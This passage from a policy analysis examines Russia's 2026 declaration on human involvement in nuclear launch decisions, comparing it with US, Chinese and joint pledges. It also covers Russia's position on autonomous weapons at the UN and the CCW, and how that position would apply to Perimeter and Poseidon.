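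The first difference hardly matters, but the second might. A leader who controls a system can direct it, while one who oversees it may only watch and step in if something goes wrong. "Strict oversight" would therefore be easier to reconcile with a human on the loop. Both versions may translate the Russian word *kontrol*, which often means checking or supervision and is a well-known source of translation errors. If so, neither English word is a firm basis for conclusions. "Decisive", "involvement" and "judgment" are safer to interpret because they appear in both versions.

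Karakaev's 2024 objection to AI in the launch decision rested partly on the immaturity of the technology. By calling human involvement a constant, Russia dropped that condition, at least on paper. The commitment is also harder to disown because Russia made it in a formal document for other governments rather than in a general's interview.

### Russia's wording beside the others

The 2022 pledge, the US-China statement and the American national report of May 2026 share the same general idea but commit governments to different things.

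| | Joint pledge, 2022 | US-China statement, 2024 | US report, 2026 | Russian report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on nuclear use? | Not named | Not named | The president | The president |
| What do people do? | Keep control and stay involved | Keep control | Stay in the loop | Provide decisive involvement and judgement |
| Which actions does this cover? | All those critical to informing and executing the decision | The decision | Informing and executing decisions to start or stop nuclear use | "The field of nuclear weapons" |
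| Does the commitment name AI? | No | No, but the leaders discussed military AI at the same meeting | No | No, only "technological progress" |
| Does it exclude pre-delegation? | No | No | No | No |

Russia and the United States are the most specific about who decides. Each names its president, though this mostly repeats existing rules. The 2022 pledge refers only to "sovereign decisions" because it had to cover three countries with different constitutions.

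Russia's wording is the broadest on paper. "The field of nuclear weapons" could include missile warning, target planning, maintenance and the guarding of bases. The Western texts are narrower but more useful, because "informing" and "executing" identify two stages at which an outsider can ask who does what. Russia's wording leaves unclear exactly where the "field" ends, and whether people must be decisive at every stage or only somewhere in the process.

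If a president merely approved what software had worked out, Russia could call that approval decisive, so the process would satisfy the Russian wording more easily than it would the 2022 pledge.

The American formula has also changed slightly. The Trump administration's version adds "in all cases" but drops the Biden administration's words "all actions critical to", so it now covers every situation but perhaps not every important step. This may be only editing, but it shows how easily the scope of such a promise can change while its main wording stays the same.

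None of the commitments names AI, so they all cover simple automation too, but they also let a government avoid explaining what its AI does. In resolution 80/23, the Assembly had asked for policies that explicitly address systems with AI. Russia followed part of that request when it published a statement and presented it to the members of the NPT. The statement did not mention AI, describe how Russia puts the principle into practice or rule out a machine starting a decision. It is unknown whether the resolution prompted the passage.

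### What the statement leaves open

Perimeter is the hardest case for the Russian wording. If officers in the bunker still decide whether to fire the command rockets, human judgement is decisive. But they act only when the country's highest leaders are dead or out of contact, so those leaders could not be exercising strict control. In the English version in Strategic Simplicity, the leaders' control is only one part of human involvement, so Russia could argue that the officers' judgement is enough.

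An automatic trigger would be harder to defend. Russia says it ensures human involvement "on an ongoing basis", and a machine that launched missiles hours after someone switched it on would not fit that description well. Russia could still argue, as it could under the US-China wording, that switching it on was the human decision. The report does not mention Perimeter, so this is a matter of interpretation.

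Russian doctrine adds to the uncertainty. According to the translation in the NPT Briefing Book's *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), Russia must be able to inflict unacceptable damage on an enemy "under any circumstances", which presumably include the president's death. The same document gives the decision on nuclear use to the president but doesn't specify who makes it if he is dead. Perimeter was built for that situation, and the 2026 report also leaves the question unanswered.

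Pre-delegation raises a similar problem. Elsewhere in the report, Russia writes that control over its nuclear weapons is centralised in all cases and "is not transferred to anyone". Read literally, this would forbid giving launch authority in advance to officers in a reserve command post. But the sentence comes from a passage about Belarus, where Russia has stationed nuclear weapons, and is meant to show that Russia has not handed them to another state, which the NPT would forbid. Russia could also say that a reserve post under the General Staff is part of the central command. The sentence is therefore weak evidence about what Russian officers are allowed to do if Moscow is destroyed.

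Using AI for advice is consistent with the statement because a person still makes the final choice, but that person may have few options left to choose from. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball warned that the speed of AI could weaken human oversight of both the decision and the plans behind it. Officers draw up nuclear plans long before a crisis. If software had shaped the options, a president could choose freely among them and never learn about one that the software had discarded.

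The United States shares this problem. The commander of US nuclear forces, quoted by Kimball, said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast amounts of data. The US promise to keep a human in the loop for "informing" decisions applies to such work, but the United States has not said what that human must be able to check.

Russia offered no way to verify its statement, and neither did the other governments. But Russia also argued against more openness in general. Sokov quotes its view that a "mechanical enhancement of transparency" does not necessarily reduce strategic risks, and Russia warned that a careless policy could increase them. This is partly reasonable for nuclear command, because an enemy who knew exactly how Perimeter's crew checks whether the leadership is alive could try to deceive the crew. But Russia could, without revealing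 where the crew sits or how it communicates, state that a crew must always act before the command rockets fire.

### A real convergence or a costless sentence?

On a hopeful reading, Russia has accepted a principle that the other four recognised nuclear-weapon states had already accepted. It did so voluntarily, in the same forum where the United States, Britain and France made their pledge in 2022. Russia's terms are similar to theirs, and it presented human involvement as permanent. Strategic Simplicity described this as encouraging and as a possible area of agreement for the Review Conference. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, had called for action on the issue in its working papers, as had Brazil and the New Agenda Coalition, a smaller group that campaigns for disarmament.

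The report's wording also contrasts with Russia's earlier caution. In December 2024, Russia told the UN that it opposed terms such as "context-appropriate human control and judgement" in international agreements because international law does not define them clearly. Russia did not formally contradict itself, since a national report is not an agreement. But if it was deeply uncomfortable with such language, it could have left it out of the report, as it had left it out of its public diplomacy for years.

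A sceptical reading is that Russia included the passage to win over the countries that wanted such a statement. Sokov expected Russia to use the conference to win support in the Global South, where it saw an opportunity after the American and Israeli attacks on Iran. A sentence about human judgement would please many of those countries without requiring Russia to change any equipment. Strategic Simplicity notes that the report as a whole presents Russia as the responsible power and the United States as the destructive one. The passage supports that portrayal whether or not it describes a real constraint.

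The best evidence for the sceptics is elsewhere in the report. Russia made clear that it would not pursue measures to reduce nuclear risks through the group of five nuclear-weapon states, arguing that such measures depend on the wider security environment and could achieve nothing in present conditions. Yet in October 2025 it had told the First Committee that discussion of AI in nuclear command should take place mainly among nuclear-armed states. If Russia rejects the General Assembly because it thinks the subject belongs to the nuclear powers, but also declines to work with the other recognised nuclear powers on reducing risks, it is hard to see where the discussion would take place.

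Russia could answer that it wants a single negotiation about strategic stability, not separate talks about risk reduction. This answer would make its position consistent, but it would also postpone any detailed discussion of human control until relations with the West improve a great deal.

Russia did not refuse every measure. It said it would continue several older ones, including direct communication lines and advance notification of missile launches. Both help people exercise judgement. During the Norwegian rocket scare of 1995, a working notification system would have done more for human control than any declaration. But Sokov writes that Russia offers little beyond these existing measures.

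A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much such a statement should reassure an outsider. Suppose that the outsider initially sees a 10 percent chance that a government plans to automate nuclear launches. A government without such a plan would make a general statement about human judgement with a probability of 0.9. One with a plan would make it with a probability of 0.7, because the vague wording would hardly get in its way. After hearing the statement, the outsider should lower the estimate only slightly:

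(0.1 × 0.7) ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.08, or 8 percent.

Suppose the government makes a more specific claim, such as that no command rocket can fire unless an officer acts at that moment. A government that planned an automatic trigger might be much less willing to say this, since a defector or a foreign intelligence service could expose the lie. If the probability that it would make the claim anyway is 0.2, and the other numbers stay the same, the estimate falls to about 2 percent. The second statement is no easier to inspect than the first, but it is more reassuring because it would be riskier to make falsely.

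I think the statement shows real agreement on the principle but not yet on practice. It is a little better than Russia's earlier silence, and the sceptics have no evidence that it is false. But the governments agree partly because the principle requires so little. All five can accept that people should matter in nuclear decisions while disagreeing about, or never examining, what those people must know and do.

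### The Review Conference of 2026

The Review Conference opened in New York on 27 April and gave Russia an opportunity to build on its statement. Russia's chief delegate spoke in the general debate two days later. In *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Belousov (2026) referred delegates to the national report for the steps Russia had taken under the treaty, but did not mention AI or human control. The message from Putin that he read out did not mention them either. Most of the speech was about Iran, American and European nuclear policy, and peaceful nuclear energy.

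This silence is some, though not strong, evidence against the hopeful reading. A government that wanted credit for a new commitment would probably mention it, but a speech in the general debate has to cover the whole treaty, and the attacks on Iran were a far more promising subject for Russia. The omission suggests that human control was a low priority for Moscow, not that Moscow had changed its mind.

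The other way to give the principle more weight was to include it in the conference's final document. In a statement on disarmament on 5 May, the Russian Federation (2026) referred delegates to two of its working papers for the wording it wanted. But the conference ended without adopting a final document, which left the nuclear-weapon states with separate statements and no common text, as in 2022.

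Belousov discussed the outcome at a seminar in Moscow in June. According to PIR Center (2026), he said the main division was between supporters of immediate, unconditional disarmament and the nuclear-weapon states. He did not consider the missing document a tragedy, because the treaty remained in force and its members had agreed to continue the review process.

At the same seminar, the Russian arms control researcher Dmitry Stefanovich complained that a statement by the United States, Britain and France did not include the term "arms control". The three countries had put forward the idea of multilateral negotiations on strategic stability and risk reduction.

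That Western proposal is close in subject to what Russia had asked for in the First Committee. Russia wanted AI in nuclear command treated as part of strategic stability, mainly among countries with nuclear weapons, and negotiations of this kind could have included it. But Western governments emphasise risk reduction, which Russia considers of little use in the present climate, while Russia wants to discuss the Western policies and weapons that it regards as the source of the risk. Human control may be one of the few subjects on which they already agree, but disagreement on the others could still hold up progress on it.

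### Back at the General Assembly

Resolution 80/23 put AI in nuclear command on the provisional agenda for the Assembly's session in autumn 2026, where supporters could propose a follow-up. Russia's vote on such a text would be better evidence of its position than its statement. Russia has declared that human judgement is decisive in its nuclear affairs, so it could abstain on a similar text, or even support one, without changing any policy. A second no vote would be consistent with its views on where the discussion belongs, but it would suggest that those views matter more to Moscow than spreading the principle.

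Russia was meanwhile promoting its own AI resolution, which is easy to confuse with Mexico's. Kommersant reported on 25 November 2026 that the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, had approved a Russian draft on the governance of AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft. Its 13 points include respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy representative at the UN, presented it as a text for countries that want a digital future without dictates from a few states and corporations, and accused Western countries of trying to block it.

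The draft leaves out military uses of AI, so it has no bearing on nuclear command. That omission is normal for an economic committee and doesn't show that Russia was avoiding the subject. But the draft does show that Russia's objection in 2025 was not to the General Assembly discussing AI as such. Russia was willing to seek a vote there on rules for civilian AI before governments had agreed on a definition of "artificial intelligence", and over the opposition of 57 countries. For nuclear weapons, however, it had treated the missing definition as a reason to wait.

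## How the nuclear stance fits Russia's position on autonomous weapons

Russia takes much the same position on autonomous weapons as on nuclear command. It accepts that people should stay in control, but wants each state to decide how and resists binding international rules. Russia is stricter about nuclear weapons in one respect, because it names the president and the rest of the highest leadership as the people in charge. For other weapons, it holds that control can also come from a system's design and from limits that officers set before they use it. Both Perimeter and Poseidon could count as under human control by that looser standard, although Russia has never claimed this.

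### What Russia means by human control

Russia set out its general position most clearly in a comment on General Assembly resolution 79/239, on AI in the military domain. Russia almost certainly submitted the comment in 2025. The Arms Control Association dates it to December 2024, but that is when the Assembly adopted the resolution.

In the comment, Russia calls human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint". It holds that a person is always responsible for a decision to use force, and that with these weapons this person is the official who assigns the mission and orders their use. It also holds that each state should choose its own forms of control, which may include "means other than direct control".

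Russia lists eight means of human control over autonomous weapons. One of them, a person switching the weapon off, applies while it is operating. Most of the others apply before then, such as making the weapon reliable, testing it in real conditions, training the people who use it, and limiting its targets, area, duration and scale of use. The list also includes checks on how the weapon's parts are made and disposed of.

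Suppose an officer sends a drone to attack radars inside a square ten kilometres across for the next two hours. The drone finds a radar and fires without further human approval. In Russia's view, the officer has still exercised control by choosing the kind of target, the area and the time. Gerald Mako's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, similarly describes Russia as arguing that commanders can keep oversight through planning and the authority to abort, without approving each attack.

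This is a reasonable way to think about some weapons, such as a homing torpedo, which finds its target after launch without anyone approving its final course change. But the argument depends on how tight the limits are, and Russia does not want an international standard for them. It rejects "meaningful human control" and similar phrases because it says they have no general relation to law and only politicise the discussion. It also rejects the term "reliability", although increased reliability is the first item on its own list. Since Russia evidently wants reliable weapons, it seems to object to other countries judging its weapons by these terms.

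Russia has not always made human control a priority. At a UN debate in May 2023, a Russian diplomat said that many delegations put human control first, but that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different", according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

Russia also argues that AI can make warfare more lawful by reducing the harm that results from an operator's errors, state of mind and "moral, religious, ethical attitudes". It may have been thinking of hatred or a desire for revenge, but the phrase also covers conscience. The argument is a poor fit for nuclear weapons, because an attitude that Russia lists as a problem in a drone operator could be the last safeguard against a launch through Perimeter. Yarynich valued the system's crew precisely because the officers might see no point in retaliating.

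Mako tests the claim about lawful warfare against the war in Ukraine and finds that it fails. In 2025 short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288, a 120 percent rise in casualties over 2024. Some of the drones were guided through a fibre-optic cable that jamming could not affect, so operators kept control until impact, and Russian forces used such drones to deliberately hunt civilians. Mako concludes that Russia's AI-assisted weapons have undermined the laws of war. The cable-guided drones better support the conclusion that human control establishes who made a decision but does not prevent a terrible one, since their operators had almost complete control. The same is true of a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

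### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Russia prefers to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states that decide by consensus. A CCW agreement would not apply to nuclear command, because the treaty covers conventional arms. But the talks are the best recent evidence of how Russia responds when other states try to make human control a rule.

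In December 2025 the General Assembly urged CCW members to finish the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, with a view to future negotiations. Russia and the United States were among the six countries that voted against, while 164 voted in favour, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

By September 2026 the CCW's expert group had a draft that most members supported. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that the United States and Russia then proposed late changes and deletions. The US position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States wanted something closer to guidelines because it considered existing law sufficient, and Russia, India and Turkey supported that position.

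The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). The dispute was over observers' rights. Løvold had written the day before the conference opened that diplomats expected Russia to object to the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations such as the European Union speak (*Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, 2026). Delegates got around the Russian veto by continuing informally, according to Stanciuc (*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026).

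Most of the members that took a position wanted to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen supported a deadline of one year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the proposal shrank:

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
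| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 version. The second objection is odd, since the CCW's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. This account comes from Løvold, who campaigns for a treaty and was describing a closed meeting, so the details of who opposed which word are less certain than the outcome.

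Negotiators announced the deal on 21 November. The expert group will report in 2028. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), any rules the group suggests could be binding or optional. Because the group works by consensus, Russia or the United States can still block binding rules.

Russia caused most of the open obstruction, but other countries also opposed a treaty. The United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that about 100 states supported such rules, and that Russian and American delegates gathered around the Swiss chair as the original deadline approached.

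The table also suggests that Russia's last objections changed less than they might seem to. Before 2:00 on Saturday, supporters of a treaty had already given up a guaranteed binding protocol in the hope of satisfying both Moscow and Washington. Russia then removed the promise to negotiate and the mention of bans. Those removals matter for the next two years, but there would have been no treaty mandate even if Russia had agreed at 2:00.

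### Where the two positions match and where they differ

The comparison below sets Russia's papers on military AI beside its 2026 national report and its objections to resolution 80/23.

| | Autonomous weapons and military AI | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| What Russia has accepted | Its own policy and non-binding principles from 2019 | Its own declaration |
| International demands | Opposes new binding rules | Voted against a non-binding UN demand |
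| Who is in control | The official who orders the weapon's use | The president and the highest leadership |
| When people exercise control | During design, planning and use | "On an ongoing basis" |
| Where to discuss it | The CCW expert group and the UN Disarmament Commission | Mainly among nuclear-armed states |
| Definitions | Must come before restrictions | Must come before commitments |
| Verification | Voluntary exchanges only | Offers none and doubts the value of more transparency |

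Russia has consistently preferred a national declaration to a binding rule. The United States has also promised human control over nuclear use while resisting a treaty on autonomous weapons. In December 2025 both countries voted against all three General Assembly resolutions on these subjects: nuclear command, military AI in general and autonomous weapons. Israel, North Korea and Burundi did the same. Britain and France opposed only the nuclear one.

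Russia makes nearly the same argument about definitions in both debates. In a June working paper, the Russian Federation (2026) writes that even the term "AI" needs further agreement, and that discussing bans or restrictions before then would be premature. This argument is more convincing when applied to a treaty than to a declaration. A treaty that bans a class of weapons has to define the class, whereas a government describing its own practice can explain what it means by each word.

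In a 2024 paper, Russia proposed defining autonomous weapons as only those fully autonomous, uncrewed devices "other than ordnance" that carry out missions "without any involvement of the operator". A weapon that an operator only switches on might fall outside this definition. Russia could probably sign a treaty that used it and keep nearly all its current weapons.

Russia's positions on nuclear and autonomous weapons also match closely on verification, since both leave outsiders having to rely on Russia's word. The first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Russia points out that states need not publish or share the results, and it opposes a common procedure for the checks. Strategic Simplicity quotes Russia's national report as rejecting "universally applicable templates" for nuclear transparency.

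Russia is less consistent about where the discussion should take place. It demands that all states take part in discussions of military AI, and it calls the REAIM summits "destructive" because it says a limited group of countries would work out standards and impose them on everyone else. But it told the First Committee that discussion of AI in nuclear command should take place mainly among the states with nuclear weapons.

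The difference is partly reasonable, since far more countries own drones than nuclear weapons. But the choice of forum also suits Russia in each case. Russia can block a decision in the CCW, and nuclear-armed states could not reach a common agreement without Russia. In the General Assembly, it has one vote and lost all three of those ballots in 2025.

Russia could have linked its positions on nuclear use and autonomous weapons in June 2026, when UN members met in Geneva to discuss military AI. Numerous participants stressed that humans must make decisions on nuclear use (Arms Control Association, 2026). Russia had said something very similar in its national report three months earlier. Yet its working paper for the talks does not mention nuclear weapons, probably because it wants to keep that subject out of such meetings.

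The two positions differ most clearly on who decides. An official of any rank could be responsible for an autonomous drone, provided they ordered its use and understood how it worked. For nuclear weapons, Russia names the president and adds strict control by the highest military and political leaders. It also describes human involvement as decisive and permanent, words that do not appear in its papers on other weapons. A centralised rule makes sense from Moscow's point of view because it protects the leadership from its own officers as well as from machines. Russia had this rule long before anyone asked it about AI.

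Russia's general position on autonomous weapons, however, is more detailed about how people exercise control. Russia asks for a way to intervene, realistic tests and operators who know the system. The national report identifies who is in charge of nuclear weapons but contains no comparable detail on what being in charge involves.

### What the general position would mean for Perimeter and Poseidon

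None of Russia's three papers on military AI mentions Perimeter, Poseidon or nuclear weapons, so applying the papers to these systems is an inference. If it is enough for humans to control a system's design and activation, both Perimeter and Poseidon can count as under human control.

The hardest case for Russia's position is the version of Perimeter with an automatic trigger, which the Soviet military apparently rejected. An official would switch it on in a crisis and, on the Russian account, be responsible for what followed. The off switch would limit how long it was used, the mix of sensors would make it more reliable, and trained officers and tests like the one in 1984 would cover other items on Russia's list of control measures. The system would therefore satisfy most of the list even though no one would decide to launch at the time. A Perimeter with a crew in the bunker would meet Russia's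 standard much more easily.

Poseidon would meet the standard in a similar way. The president would order its use, somebody would enter the target and a trained crew would release it. It might be impossible to stop the torpedo afterwards, but the ability to intervene is only one of the eight means. Russia might not count Poseidon as an autonomous weapon, because a torpedo is normally considered ordnance. A version that waited on the seabed for months would be harder to exclude, though a human would still have to send the signal.

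The best objection to this inference is that Russia asks for more than good design. In its comment on resolution 79/239, it says that the control system "should provide for intervention" to change how a weapon operates, including by shutting it down, and that control relies on all the information available when a person decides to use force. An official who switched on an automatic Perimeter could not know what its sensors would later detect, and once the links to the General Staff were dead, nobody might be left to switch it off. A Poseidon without a receiver would also fail the requirement for intervention, because no order could reach it.

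A Russian lawyer could argue that switching the system on counts as the decision to use force, so the relevant information is whatever the official knew at that time. Russia also allows an "upper-level control system" to intervene instead of a person, and that could be another machine. Russia lists intervention among the things that *can* provide control, which suggests that a state may choose others instead. In its working paper of June 2026, Russia mentions intervention only in that list and leaves out the sentence saying that a weapon *should* allow it. But Russia cites its earlier comment there as the source of its principles, so it has probably not dropped the requirement.

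Another defence of Poseidon is that nobody can recall a ballistic missile either, so a strict duty to allow intervention after launch would rule out most of Russia's nuclear arsenal and everyone else's. This may be one reason why Russia excludes ordnance from its definition of autonomous weapons. But Poseidon takes much longer to arrive than a ballistic missile, which weakens the comparison.

On balance, the objection succeeds against an automatic Perimeter, because a launch that happens days after the last human decision cannot reasonably be called "controlled". The objection is weaker against Poseidon, where a person orders a particular attack on a particular target, and it does not apply to a Perimeter whose crew is free to refuse.

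There is also a reason not to apply the general standard to nuclear weapons at all. Limits on area, time and scale make a drone safer by containing the damage from a mistake. In the invented example, the worst the drone could do is attack the wrong thing inside a ten-kilometre square. Perimeter's conditions limit when it can act but do little to limit the damage, since it exists to launch whatever is left of the arsenal. If its sensors were wrong, it could cause a nuclear war even with every design limit working as intended.
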